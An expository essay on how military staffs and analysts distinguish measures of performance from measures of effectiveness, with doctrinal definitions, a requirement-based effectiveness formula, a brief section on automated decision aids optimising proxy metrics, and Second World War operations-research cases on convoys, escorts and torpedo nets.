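# Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness in automated decisions

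## What the two kinds of measure are

Military staffs judge an operation by two kinds of measure. A measure of performance shows how well a unit carries out a task. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the result the commander wanted is happening. The distinction also applies to any organisation that acts through instructions, and to software that makes or recommends decisions.

Suppose an army unit is ordered to train police recruits in a district where armed gangs rob and kill people. Its measures of performance could include how many classes it held on schedule, how many recruits attended and how many passed the final test. The training is meant to make the district safer, so measures of effectiveness could include the monthly number of killings or the share of residents who will walk to the market after dark. These may not improve even if the unit holds every class on schedule.

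Holding the classes is the unit's task, the action it has been ordered to perform, and the safer district is the objective, the result the operation is meant to bring about. In *A Primer on Developing Measures of Effectiveness*, McCormick (2010), a US Army major who taught at the Army's staff college, added two terms from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes work. An output is the goods or services an activity produces, and an outcome is the change or benefit that results from them. In the police case, the output is trained recruits and the outcome is fewer killings. McCormick treats measures of output as analogous to measures of performance, and measures of outcome as analogous to measures of effectiveness. The two pairs correspond closely, although analysts disagree about borderline cases.

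Nobody can observe safety directly, so a staff has to infer it from specific pieces of information called indicators. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual from the centre that writes shared guidance for the US military services, includes a procedure for finding them. The staff starts with a statement of the outcome it wants and checks whether the statement is specific enough to guide subordinate units. If not, the staff splits it into narrower statements and checks those. For each statement that is specific enough, the staff lists the questions it would need to answer to tell whether it is achieving the outcome. It then narrows those questions until it can answer them by observation, and the answers are the indicators.

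The manual's worked example is close to the police case. A headquarters abroad wanted to help a partner country build professional and self-sustaining security institutions. The assessors split this goal into five objectives, one of which was properly trained security forces. They were not sure what "properly trained" meant, and had to split that objective twice more before they could ask questions of fact. ALSSA advises against skipping these steps and going straight to a list of things to count. Staffs that do so end up with a long list they cannot prioritize, and they do not understand how its items relate to one another.

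### The wording of US doctrine

Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, is the main US manual for planning operations that involve more than one military service. Its latest edition is dated 1 July 2025, and the Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning* (2026), the syllabus of a course for mid-career officers, assigns readings from it. ALSSA's manual came out in April 2026 but still lists the December 2020 edition, as amended in July 2024, among its references. ALSSA credits its definitions of the two measures to Joint Publication 5-0 without naming an edition.

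In that wording, a measure of performance is "an indicator to gauge how well an action is executed". A measure of effectiveness is "an indicator used to measure change in a current system state". The staff detects that change by comparing several observations over time. "System" here means whatever the operation is trying to influence, such as a district, a militia or a government.

Before 2017, joint doctrine used longer definitions that called both measures criteria. A measure of performance was a criterion for assessing friendly actions, explicitly tied to accomplishing a task. A measure of effectiveness was a criterion for assessing changes in behaviour, capability or the operational environment, explicitly tied to an end state, an objective or an effect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (2017) introduced new definitions. ALSSA reports that the assessment community thought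 these simplified matters, because both measures were now kinds of indicator.

The current, simplified definition of a measure of effectiveness does not mention an objective, so read alone it would cover a record of any change. The assessment plan now has to link each measure to an objective. ALSSA has staffs build the plan by listing the effects that should support each objective, and under each effect the tasks that should produce it. Measures of effectiveness attach to effects, and measures of performance attach to tasks. A numbering scheme ties every item back to its objective, so measure of performance 1.1.1.1 belongs to task 1.1.1, which serves effect 1.1, which serves objective 1.

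The U.S. Air Force's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2020) cut its detailed discussion of the two measures on the ground that both were types of indicator. ALSSA's current edition, from 2026, has a new appendix on them. The appendix argues that the terms are useful because they separate two facts that a single word would blur, and that completing a task is not enough to show that an operation has worked.

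The appendix also gives sample measures for an imaginary operation around a "City A". The measures of performance are changes in what friendly forces do, namely the numbers of sorties flown against approved targets, missions against such targets and messages delivered to chosen audiences. The measures of effectiveness are changes on the enemy's side, including the numbers of combat patrols, improvised bombs on the main supply route and pessimistic signals sent between enemy units. The sample measures of performance count how much the force did, although the definition is about how well it did it. A Navy example elsewhere in the manual is closer to the definition because it compares the forces working on each task with the forces assigned to it.

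A measure of effectiveness tracks change, so it needs a baseline. ALSSA tells staffs to establish one before the operation begins. In its example, a unit has to secure a border that proxy forces have attacked for two years, and the records of those two years are the baseline. Without them, the unit could count the attacks in its first month but couldn't tell whether attacks had increased or decreased.

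### The paired questions

According to ALSSA, staffs use measures of performance to answer "Are we doing things right?" and measures of effectiveness to answer "Are we doing the right things?" Measures of performance are usually easy to choose, and staffs track them in the matrices they use to run the operation. Measures of effectiveness are typically hard to choose. ALSSA adds that neither kind ranks above the other in a hierarchy. A staff therefore cannot add up its measures of performance to get a measure of effectiveness.

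The slogan comes from management writing and is usually attributed to Peter Drucker, whose texts support the attribution. In "Managing for Business Effectiveness" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1963), Drucker contrasted doing the right things with doing things right, and remarked that nothing is so useless as doing efficiently what nobody should be doing at all. He used the contrast again in the first chapter of *The Effective Executive* (1967) to distinguish manual work, where efficiency is enough, from the work of executives, who have to get the right things done. How the phrase reached military doctrine is less clear. ALSSA prints the two questions without a source and lists nothing by Drucker in its references or suggested reading.

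The borrowing was inexact because Drucker contrasted effectiveness with efficiency, not with performance. Efficiency concerns how much money, time or effort a result takes, while performance in the military sense concerns whether a unit did the task properly. A unit that trains its recruits to a high standard but spends far too much doing so has performed well without being efficient.

The measure behind the second question is also not enough to answer it. A falling number of killings shows that the district is getting safer. To conclude that training police was the right thing to do, the staff must also establish that the training caused the drop. Analysts call this step attribution, and it depends on a theory of how the task leads to the result.

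### Four combinations

McCormick works through such a theory for a staff that must strengthen a weak government after a war. The staff's research suggests that foot patrols in populated areas make residents more secure, as one study reported of Kosovo in the 1990s, and that illegitimate violence falls when residents are secure. Less violence should then help the government control its territory. McCormick keeps this last step separate because a staff that defines its problem as violence has already assumed that less violence will strengthen the government. Each link in the chain is a hypothesis. The patrols are simple to measure by their number, their length and the area they cover, but the later links are harder to measure.

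If falling violence is the objective, the task and the objective can combine in four ways.

| | Violence falls | Violence does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrols go out as planned** | Residents tell the patrols where gunmen are hiding, arrests follow, and attacks become rarer. | Residents come to see the soldiers as occupiers, and attacks continue. |
| **Patrols go out late or not at all** | Two rival militias agree on a truce for reasons of their own, and attacks become rarer. | Gunmen hold the streets after dark, and attacks continue. |

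McCormick warns of the top right-hand case, in which more patrols might only alienate the population. According to ALSSA, a properly executed task can fail in this way because it may have been the wrong task or the adversary may have found a counter to it. McCormick adds a third possibility, that the theory is sound but the indicator is flawed. Police records include only reported violence, and reconstruction projects can draw insurgent attacks because they are successful. A staff might see the recorded figures rise and abandon patrols that were working.

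In the bottom right-hand case the staff has learned nothing about its plan, because nobody carried it out. The staff could not tell this from the violence figures alone, which look the same whether the patrols failed or never happened. The commander needs a different plan if the patrols failed, but needs to get the existing plan carried out if they never happened. This seems the best simple argument for keeping measures of performance even when effectiveness is what everyone cares about.

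Success without performance, at the bottom left, is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it. A commander who watched only the violence figures would credit the patrols and might order more of them in the next district, where there is no truce. Even success with performance, at the top left, doesn't prove that one caused the other. McCormick reads the "surge" of US troops into Baghdad as a two-step hypothesis that more troops would reduce insurgent violence and that less violence would lead to reconciliation between Sunni and Shiite factions. A fall in violence after the troops arrived was consistent with the first step, but according to McCormick, an analyst can only reduce the uncertainty about what caused it.

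### What automation changes

All of these gaps can arise without automation. Automation makes them more serious because software works on the quantity its designers specified and takes no account of the purpose behind it unless someone has built that in. Suppose a headquarters uses a decision aid, software that ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides, to propose targets around City A, and its designers score it by how many approved targets it puts forward each day. An officer filling the same quota by hand might notice that the supply route was no safer and say so, but the software will go on producing targets. The problem goes further with a system that learns, because training adjusts the system to increase its feedback signal, the measured quantity that stands for success. If that signal is a measure of performance, training will improve performance, and any gain in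 effectiveness will depend on how closely the two move together. According to Goodhart's law, that link may weaken under pressure to raise the measure.

Speed matters because the two measures become available at different times. The number of targets proposed is known at once, while a change in the number of bombs on a road shows only after weeks of comparison with a baseline. A human staff makes a limited number of decisions in those weeks, but an automated system can make thousands, all by the same rule. If several headquarters run the same software, they will all make the same mistake. Speed and uniformity also multiply the benefit when the measured quantity does track the objective, so the results depend heavily on the choice of measure, which people make before the system runs.

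## Where the line between performance and effectiveness falls

Different fields use the terms "measure of performance" and "measure of effectiveness" in different ways. Campaign staffs use them to separate a task from its effect on the enemy or the population. Engineers and weapons buyers use them to separate an attribute of a system, such as its range, from success in a mission. A smaller mathematical literature calculates effectiveness by comparing measured performance with what a user asked for. A commander who reads in a contractor's report that a sensor is "90% effective" may therefore understand the word differently than the contractor meant it.

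### Three usages

In the campaign usage, the two measures usually describe the actions of different people. ALSSA's example of a measure of performance is the gallons of diesel that a unit supplies each month to the host nation's security forces, which the unit controls. Its example of a measure of effectiveness is the number of tips that reach a hotline each month, which the unit does not control because it depends on whether other people call.

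NATO's wording adds a deadline. According to CIMIC-COE, the alliance's centre for civil-military cooperation, a measure of effectiveness assesses whether the force is on track to reach the intended state in the planned time. If a district grew safer at half the planned rate, a US measure would show improvement, but a NATO staff would have to report that the force was not on track.

In engineering usage, effectiveness is a property of a piece of equipment or a unit at work. *The Measurement of Effectiveness* (Anderson, McBryde and colleagues, 1973), a US Army pamphlet for officers who compared proposed combat systems, defined a measure of effectiveness as a criterion of how far a system performs its assigned task under stated conditions. Campaign doctrine now defines a measure of performance in nearly the same way. In the pamphlet, a measure of performance was a raw quantity, such as a gun's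 firing rate. The analyst divided this by the required rate to get a measure of effectiveness, so a gun that fires six rounds a minute against a requirement of eight would score 0.75.

A year later, *Measures of Effectiveness Handbook* (Rau, 1974), a guide for the US Navy's testers, treated the difference as one of degree. It distinguished four levels of evaluation: the subsystem, the system, the platform (a ship or an aircraft) and the force. Measures become less "performance oriented" and more "effectiveness oriented" from the subsystem up to the force. In naval gunfire, for example, analysts measure a single gun's accuracy, range and firing rate. One level up, they measure how long a battery must fire to do a specified amount of damage to typical targets. For a whole fire-support force, they count the targets that disappear before effective fire begins.

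Acquisition officials use two further kinds of measure at the lower end of this scale. Technical performance measures track how far a system in development has met, or will probably meet, selected technical goals. Key performance parameters are the few attributes so important that a programme counts as a failure if its product misses them. Each has a threshold, which is the lowest acceptable value, and a more ambitious target value called the "objective". Operational testers class key performance parameters as measures of performance, and a missile could meet all of them yet do little for the fleet that bought it.

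### Calculating effectiveness from a requirement

The mathematical usage arose partly in response to the other two. In *A consistent multi-user, multi-goal framework for assessing system performance*, Reed and Fenwick (2010) objected that British and American analysts had come to call any performance measure at the war-fighting level a "measure of effectiveness", regardless of what a user needed. They returned to an older definition, which they traced to US command-and-control research. Under that definition, a measure of effectiveness is the extent to which a measure of performance satisfies a declared user requirement.

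Reed began the work around 1992, after colleagues, including a Royal Air Force officer, grew dissatisfied with the existing ways of rating systems that compile a picture of the air. Those colleagues supplied six requirements for a sound measure of effectiveness:

1. It has a rigorous logical basis, with nothing arbitrary in it.
2. Its values have a physical meaning and lie on a well-defined scale.
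3. Analysts can calculate it easily.
4. It can handle any type of data, including categories as well as numbers.
5. There is a way to combine several measures into an overall one.
6. It can take in any expression of what users require, whether objective or subjective.

Some older formulas used a sharp threshold, so that a position error of 1.99 km was completely acceptable and one of 2.01 km completely unacceptable. Others gave a system full marks for reaching the theoretical best performance, even when that fell well short of what the user had asked for. This second criticism also applies to part of the Army's 1973 advice, which let analysts divide by either the best possible value or the required one. Reed and Fenwick also criticised a formula for rating automatic trackers that divided each error by the tracker's own estimate of its uncertainty. A tracker could improve its score by reporting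 more uncertainty, even if its errors stayed the same.

Their own definition starts from a simple ratio, the fraction of a system's observations that the user would accept. To avoid sharp thresholds, they let acceptance vary between 0 and 1. A "user function" f(x) gives the acceptability of an observation x, and p(x) is the probability density of the system's observations. The measure of effectiveness M is then the average acceptability:

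M = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

Suppose a tracker estimates the heading of a submarine. Its errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, and the user's acceptance falls away from 1 along a bell curve of width u, so that f(x) = exp(−x²/2u²). The integral then reduces to

M = u / √(u² + s²)

If the user's width is 5 degrees, an error of 5 degrees has an acceptability of about 0.61. A tracker whose standard deviation is also 5 degrees scores 5/√50, or 0.71. If engineers halve that standard deviation, the score rises to 0.89. If a user with a stricter requirement, a width of 2.5 degrees, takes over the original tracker, the score falls to 0.45 even though the tracker's performance has not changed.

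The same rule works for categories. A system might assign a vessel a probability of 0.60 of being an enemy, 0.25 of being neutral and 0.15 of being friendly. If the vessel is an enemy, the score is 0.60 for a user who accepts only the correct class.

The ratio in the definition measures the share of observations that are acceptable. Reed and Fenwick mention a second ratio, the share of the requirement that the observations cover, as the right one for judging how much of a surveillance area a sonar covers, but they set it aside. A sonar that reported rarely but always accurately would do very well on the first ratio and could do badly on the second. In their simulation, the tracking scores simply have gaps when the sonar fails to detect the submarine. They note that an analyst can add a separate measure for detection, but the analyst has to remember to add it.

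The simulation had one friendly and one hostile submarine, two sonar sensors, two versions of a tracker, and two naval users who set different requirements. Over 20 runs, the trackers' overall scores differed by more than the 95% confidence limits at 13 of 79 moments, while chance alone would produce about four such differences. Reed and Fenwick concluded that the second tracker was significantly less effective. That result is useful to someone choosing between the trackers, but it does not show whether either would help a navy keep the hostile submarine out of its waters. A campaign staff would therefore call the exercise a careful measurement of performance.

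For a single anti-submarine patrol, the usages might produce these measures:

| Usage | Measure of performance | Measure of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign doctrine | Hours that ships spend searching the strait | Change in the number of enemy submarines entering it |
| Engineering and acquisition | The sonar's median detection range | Submarines killed per valid chance to detect one |
| Calculated from a requirement | The tracker's heading error in degrees | How far that error satisfies the user, from 0 to 1 |

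The main strength of the calculated version is that it forces somebody to write the requirement down. But M can be no better than that requirement. If a user asks for the wrong thing, a system that supplies it will still score highly. Reed and Fenwick acknowledge that it is not trivial to work out what users need from low-level components such as sensors and trackers.

### Efficiency

Efficiency is output per unit of input, such as recruits trained per million dollars or square miles searched per hour. It differs from both performance and effectiveness. Suppose two army units each have orders to train 200 police recruits to a set standard. One trains all 200 for $4 million, and the other trains 150 for $1.5 million. The first unit performed better because it completed the task. The second was more efficient because it spent $10,000 per recruit, compared with the first unit's $20,000. Neither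 result measures effectiveness, which here depends on whether the district became safer.

The phrase "doing things right" blurs the difference between efficiency and performance, because Drucker used it to mean efficiency, while in military doctrine it means performance. An officer with a good cost report could therefore answer "yes" to the military question "Are we doing things right?" about a task that went badly.

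Military writing has not separated efficiency from effectiveness either. In a sample assessment plan in ALSSA, a naval headquarters assesses the "efficiency and effectiveness" of its force. The plan compares forces at work with forces assigned, which does not measure efficiency because it leaves out output. Anderson and colleagues treat efficiency as part of effectiveness. They say effectiveness could mean maximising performance, minimising cost or both. Reed and Fenwick list mission cost among the measures of performance.

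It seems better to treat efficiency as a ratio that can use either kind of measure. Cost per trained recruit uses an output, and cost per killing prevented uses an outcome. The second ratio is more informative but harder to calculate, because the analyst must first establish how many killings the training prevented. Both ratios can improve while results get worse. If a government halves the budget and keeps 60% of the reduction in killings, more people die even though the reduction per dollar rises by 20%.

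Speed is also a form of efficiency, with time as the input. In 2025 the US Department of Defense set out to field weapons faster by dismantling the Joint Staff's process for validating the armed services' requirements. The memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, left those requirements to the services. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), a service official welcomed the speed but said the big question was whether the services were "moving faster in the right direction".

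### Hard cases

Some measures seem to be measures of both performance and effectiveness. Anderson and colleagues imagined two night-vision devices that each detect 90% of the targets presented to them. When a tactical unit uses them, the first detects 75% of all the unit's targets and the second only 50%. So about 83% of the unit's targets were presented to the first device and about 56% to the second, perhaps because soldiers could carry the first to more places. For an engineer trying to improve the device's components, 90% is a reasonable measure of effectiveness. For the unit's commander, it measures only the equipment's performance, and 75% and 50% are the figures that matter. A campaign commander could regard even those as measures of performance, since a unit might spot every gunman in a district without making it any safer.

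The pamphlet also describes a real troop test that used a measure suited to a different decision. The Army was comparing a standard doctrine with an experimental one, and troops detected 50% of enemy targets under both. Under the standard doctrine, however, a very low percentage of friendly targets were detected. Anderson and colleagues judged that the percentage of enemy targets detected would have been the right measure for choosing an intelligence system, but that choosing a doctrine required comparing the two sides' detections.

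Deterrence is difficult for another reason, because success is an event that does not happen. The sample naval plan in ALSSA includes a phase meant to deter an enemy from attacking. The staff wants to see that enemy forces do not dispute control of a territory, and it judges this by the frequency, amount and location of incidents with enemy submarines, ships and aircraft, along with written assessments from subordinate commanders. The line is easy to draw here, with the force's presence as performance and the enemy's restraint as effectiveness, but the restraint is hard to interpret. If a month is quiet, the force may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have intended to attack. If incidents rise, the enemy may have grown bolder, or there may only be more patrols at sea to run into it.

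Rau gives a smaller example of this type. In the Vietnam War, US aircraft carried the SHRIKE, a missile that homed in on enemy radars. Analysts who judged it by its probability of destroying a radar would have seen a high figure that fell over time, because radar operators learned to switch off their radars. But the missile was there to protect strike aircraft, and anti-aircraft crews could not fire their missiles while their radar was off. A pilot could sometimes get the same result by turning towards the radar as if to attack. Rau proposed measuring the probability that the enemy fires no anti-aircraft missiles or, if it does fire, that all the aircraft survive. On that measure, a mission in which nobody launched a SHRIKE could be a complete success. Evidence is also easier to find for raids than for a single avoided war, because raids happen many times and analysts can compare those with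 SHRIKE escorts to those without.

Legal and moral constraints can bear on either performance or effectiveness. ALSSA's sample measures of performance count sorties against approved targets, so permission to strike is part of doing the task properly. The same manual reproduces a plan from a 2017 Marine Corps exercise that treats the legitimacy of operations as a line of effort in its own right, and so as part of what the operation is meant to achieve. Its indicators include whether the host country, the coalition and the United Nations see the force's messaging as legitimate, and legal advisers help the staff to judge them.

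Part of this overlap is only apparent. Obeying the rules is part of the force's conduct, while being regarded as legitimate is an effect on other people. A lawful strike can cause outrage, and an unlawful one may not affect how others see the force if it stays secret. But the reason not to kill civilians does not depend on who finds out. If a government is fighting to keep residents safe, each civilian its forces kill is both a failure in carrying out the task and a direct loss of what the task was meant to protect. The count of such deaths therefore measures both performance and effectiveness, and there seems to be no reason to classify it as only one.

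The greater danger is that an analyst will hide a violated constraint by averaging it with other scores. Many analysts combine scores by a weighted sum. With four equally weighted requirements, a system that scores 0.9 on three and 0 on compliance with the law still gets 0.675 overall. Reed and Fenwick instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the root, so a zero on any requirement makes the whole score zero. That looks right for a prohibition, but it works only when the system fails the requirement completely. If compliance rises to just 0.5, the overall score is 0.78. A rise in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 also fully offsets a fall in compliance from 0.9 to 0.8.

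A sharp threshold does not fully solve this either. If the analyst scores each lawful strike as 1 and each unlawful strike as 0, one unlawful strike in a hundred still produces a compliance score of 0.99, because M is an average over observations. It is better to keep a prohibition out of the average and check it as a separate condition that every action must meet. Reed and Fenwick consider hard cut-offs inappropriate in most situations, and they are probably right about position errors, but legal limits are a clear exception.

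### Whether the distinction is only relative

A sceptic could conclude from the sensor case that the distinction between performance and effectiveness has no fixed meaning. Trained police are a means to fewer killings, fewer killings are a means to a stronger government, and a stronger government is presumably a means to something else. On this view, any measure of effectiveness becomes a measure of performance once the effect is treated as a means to a further goal. The history of the terms supports this view. The Army's use of "effectiveness" in 1973 is close to the meaning of "performance" in today's doctrine, and Reed and Fenwick allow measures of effectiveness at any level of a system where a customer has a requirement.

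The distinction between performance and effectiveness depends on the decision-maker and the objective. Once both are fixed, it is settled which measures describe the means and which describe the end. Similarly, whether a town lies upstream depends on which other town it is compared with, but the answer is definite once that town is chosen, and it matters to people who drink from the river. The two night-vision devices are equally good at their own level, but one is clearly better for the unit, and a commander buying equipment for the unit needs to know which.

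Rau makes the same point with air-to-air missiles. A missile whose guidance works 95% of the time is better than one whose guidance works 80% of the time, other things being equal. But the more reliable missile may be heavier, so an aircraft can carry fewer. If the aircraft can carry four of the reliable missiles or six of the others, the expected number of well-guided shots is 3.8 for the first load and 4.8 for the second. The ranking reverses between the missile and the aircraft, so it is worth stating which level a measure applies to, but the distinction between performance and effectiveness is still worth keeping.

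This reply works only if somebody states the level. Rau advised analysts to choose measures at least one level above the thing they were testing, as did Anderson and colleagues, because equipment exists to support the next level up. The advice is sensible, but it sets no upper limit. An analyst can reasonably stop at the objective the decision-maker is responsible for, provided someone else is checking whether that objective still serves the one above it. If nobody is checking, every headquarters in the chain can report that it is effective while the campaign fails.

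Part of the distinction between performance and effectiveness also stays the same at every level of an organization. The number of robberies in a district is not an action of the brigade, the division or the ministry. And the chain of means and ends stops at safety from robbery, because people want that for its own sake.

The most serious difficulty is relating one level to the next. Reed and Fenwick hoped to derive a sensor's requirements from those of the larger system around it, and noted that this requires knowing how the lower variables influence the higher ones. Engineers can often calculate how a sonar's bearing error affects the position plotted on a screen, but a campaign staff has no comparable formula for calculating a district's safety from the number of gunmen detected.

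## How wartime analysts chose the right measure

In the Second World War, scientists advising the British and American forces on the campaign against German submarines could often link measures of performance to measures of effectiveness. They had many similar operations to compare, because convoys crossed the Atlantic every few days, aircraft patrolled the same waters every month, and crews reported each attack. This let them estimate how far a gun, an escort ship or a patrol changed the number of merchant ships that reached port. Their work became known as operations research.

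Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, collected many of the cases in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). Both had belonged to the US Navy's wartime research group. They used "measure of effectiveness" for almost any figure that showed how well an operation was going, including some that would count as measures of performance under today's doctrine. Even so, the difference between the two matters in several of their cases, because a figure that officers were already watching supported the wrong decision.

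### Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of the ships, but this was expensive and other units needed the guns. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4% of attacks. Officers argued for nearly a year over whether the guns were worth installing.

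Morse and Kimball report that the analysts settled the argument by returning to the guns' purpose, which was to protect the ship. They compared ships that fired at their attackers with ships that had no gun or did not use it. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing, 25% of the ships that did not fire in low-level bombing attacks sank, compared with 10% of those that did. Bombers under fire aimed less accurately, and the analysts found the same pattern for dive-bombing. The guns were worth their cost even though they rarely hit anything.

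An aircraft shot down is a real loss to the enemy, so the 4% figure described a result and not just an activity. It would have been a reasonable measure for a unit whose job was to wear down the enemy's air force, but the wrong one for a ship trying to deliver its cargo.

The comparison is imperfect because the ships that fired were not chosen at random. Crews taken by surprise may not have fired, and their ships may also have been easier to hit, which could explain some of the gap between 25% and 10%. But the gap is large, and the guns could be worth keeping even if they accounted for only part of it.

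### Convoys and exchange rates

Naval authorities also had to decide how large to make convoys. Morse and Kimball explain that the right measure was the percentage of all ships crossing the ocean that U-boats sank. In the raw records, a pack of U-boats sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so an analyst who compared only those counts could conclude that large convoys gave no extra protection. But if a pack sinks six ships from whichever convoy it finds, a convoy of 20 loses 30% of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses 10%.

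The fullest figures are in *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946), a report by the same Navy group. Its chapter *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* covers pack attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942. The last column of the table below is the average number of ships sunk divided by the size of the convoy.

| Ships in convoy | Pack attacks | Ships sunk per attack | Share of convoy sunk |
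|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 8 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 9.0 | 14% |

The numbers of attacks are small, and the last row is based on only two, both by larger packs than usual. Sternhell and Thorndike did not consider the data statistically beyond question, but they explained the pattern by the torpedo's range. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can pass through only three or four columns of ships, so adding more columns does not increase the number of ships it can hit.

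Larger convoys are easier for U-boats to find, which might still have made them the worse choice. The analysts estimated that a U-boat's detection range grows roughly as the cube root of the number of ships in the convoy. But grouping ships also leaves fewer convoys to find. For a fixed number of ships at sea, the number of contacts should therefore fall as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of ships in each convoy. With 64 ships per convoy, there should be a sixteenth as many contacts as if the same ships sailed alone.

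They checked this against 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. U-boats sank about one ship per convoy, whether it had 10 to 29 ships or 50 to 69. A ship in the largest group therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest.

Britain needed the cargo, so the share of ships lost was not the final objective either. Convoyed ships had to wait in port for the convoy to form and then sail more slowly than they could alone. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* includes a study of US coastal trade in June 1943, in which convoyed ships carried 69% of what they could have carried independently. The analysts assumed monthly losses at sea of 4% for convoyed ships and 20% for independent ones. On those assumptions, the convoyed fleet carries more each month after about three months, but its total cargo doesn't overtake the independent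 fleet's until after six or seven, so in a war certain to end within half a year, convoying would have saved ships but delivered less cargo.

Convoy battles also gave the analysts a use for the exchange rate, which is the ratio of enemy losses to one's own. Here it meant U-boats sunk per merchant ship sunk. Morse and Kimball found that merchant losses per attack were roughly proportional to the number of U-boats and inversely proportional to the number of escorts. U-boat losses were proportional to both numbers. With n now standing for the U-boats in the pack and c for the escorts:

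merchant ships sunk ∝ n / c

U-boats sunk ∝ n × c

exchange rate ∝ c²

The exchange rate doesn't depend on the size of the pack, but it should rise with the square of the number of escorts. Doubling the escorts should halve the merchant losses and double the U-boat losses, so the exchange rate should quadruple. This was a further argument for large convoys, since merging two convoys combines their escorts.

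The rule is only approximate. In Sternhell and Thorndike's data, attacking U-boats sank 0.88 ships each when convoys averaged 3.4 escorts, 0.75 when they averaged 6.7, and 0.34 when they averaged 11.1. Nearly doubling the escorts from 3.4 to 6.7 therefore cut losses by 15%, not by about half as the rule predicts. Morse and Kimball themselves say that the relationship fails for very small and very large numbers. Still, more escorts clearly helped. After the authorities enlarged the convoys, the exchange rate became so poor for the Germans that their U-boats left the North Atlantic routes, a larger gain than the analysts had predicted.

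Exchange rates are simplest when similar units fight each other. US fighters in the Pacific in 1943 and 1944 destroyed about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost. Morse and Kimball thought longer training, combat experience and better aircraft all contributed, but they could not say which mattered most. They had some evidence on experience from the Royal Air Force, where a pilot was about a third as likely to be shot down in his sixth combat as in his first.

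An exchange rate measures the losses in an operation, which a commander still has to weigh against what the operation achieves. Escorts that left their convoy to hunt U-boats might have improved the exchange rate while more merchant ships sank. The exchange rate worked well as a guide in the Atlantic because having more escorts per convoy both improved it and protected the ships.

### Ships saved per hundred sorties

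In late 1942 the RAF's Coastal Command could fight U-boats by sending its aircraft to escort convoys, patrol the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to and from French ports, or bomb the bases in those ports. The immediate results were hard to compare, since escorts drove U-boats away from convoys, patrols sank or delayed them, and bombing damaged repair yards. Morse and Kimball converted all of these results into merchant ships saved per hundred sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft.

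| Use of 100 sorties | How the analysts reached the figure | Ships saved |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding convoys under threat | Losses of threatened convoys with and without air escort | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | Half a U-boat sunk, worth 6 to 8 ships each, plus about 1 ship for delays | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting every convoy | U-boats threatened convoys about a tenth of the time, so 30 ÷ 10 | about 3 |
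| Bombing U-boat bases | 15 U-boat-months lost × 0.8 ships a month = 12 ships, from 1,100 sorties | about 1 |

Other data support the first figure. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* compares days between August and December 1942 when U-boats were in contact with a convoy. The U-boats torpedoed 1.75 ships a day when the convoy had no air cover and 0.60 when it had air cover, which averaged four sorties a day. The difference is 1.15 ships for four sorties, or about 29 ships per hundred sorties, although some torpedoed ships stayed afloat.

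The Bay of Biscay figure needed more assumptions. A U-boat survived for about ten months on patrol and sank about 0.8 ships a month, so sinking one saved about eight ships. Morse and Kimball's other estimate started from the six months Germany needed to train a new crew, which they counted as six ships. At 0.8 ships a month, the number would be nearer five. With that correction, the patrols saved about 3.5 ships per hundred sorties, hardly more than routine escort did.

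Morse and Kimball advised treating unlike tactics as equally good unless their results differed by a factor of about three. The difference between patrol and routine escort was smaller than that, but the advantage of guarding threatened convoys was much larger. They concluded that a very small force should guard threatened convoys, and that a somewhat larger one could probably spare some aircraft for the Bay. They added that other commands could lend bombers for raids on the bases, though those bombers could not escort convoys or patrol.

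The choice of unit also decided the conclusion of a British study of damage to cruisers. Bombs caused more than half of all cruiser casualties, so a count of casualties would have favoured protection against bombs. The Admiralty's analysts instead counted the months each cruiser was out of service, and counted a sunk cruiser as out of service for 36 months, roughly the time needed to build another. By that measure a torpedo hit was about three times as serious as a bomb hit. Many of the worst bomb casualties also came from near misses that broke the hull below the waterline. The analysts concluded that new cruisers needed better underwater protection, even if that meant less armour above the water.

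### Equipment that worked as designed

Early in the Atlantic campaign, the Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets that hung from booms to stop torpedoes. A net stopped about 85% of one German torpedo type, which made up 60% of the U-boats' stock, and 20% of the other type. On average, a net stopped 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 20%, or 59%, of the torpedoes that hit it. The nets covered about three-quarters of the ship's length, which reduced the protection to 44%.

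By January 1944, U-boats had torpedoed 25 ships that carried nets. *Safety of Independent Shipping*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, gives the results.

| Nets at time of attack | Sunk | Damaged | Undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in use | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| In use | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With the nets out, 40% of the ships sank, compared with 75% when the nets were not in use. This 47% reduction is very close to the calculated 44%. The agreement may be partly luck, because if nets did nothing, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable about one time in nine. But on this evidence the nets performed as their designers expected.

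The programme was still a poor investment. At the loss rate for unprotected ships, 7.5 of the ten ships using nets would have sunk, so the nets had saved about 3.5 ships and their cargoes. Morse and Kimball put the initial cost of fitting 590 ships at about twice the value of what was saved, before maintenance. Few of the ships that carried nets were ever attacked with torpedoes, and about half of those attacked did not have their nets out. The 44% calculation had not accounted for either fact. The analysts advised against fitting nets to any more ships.

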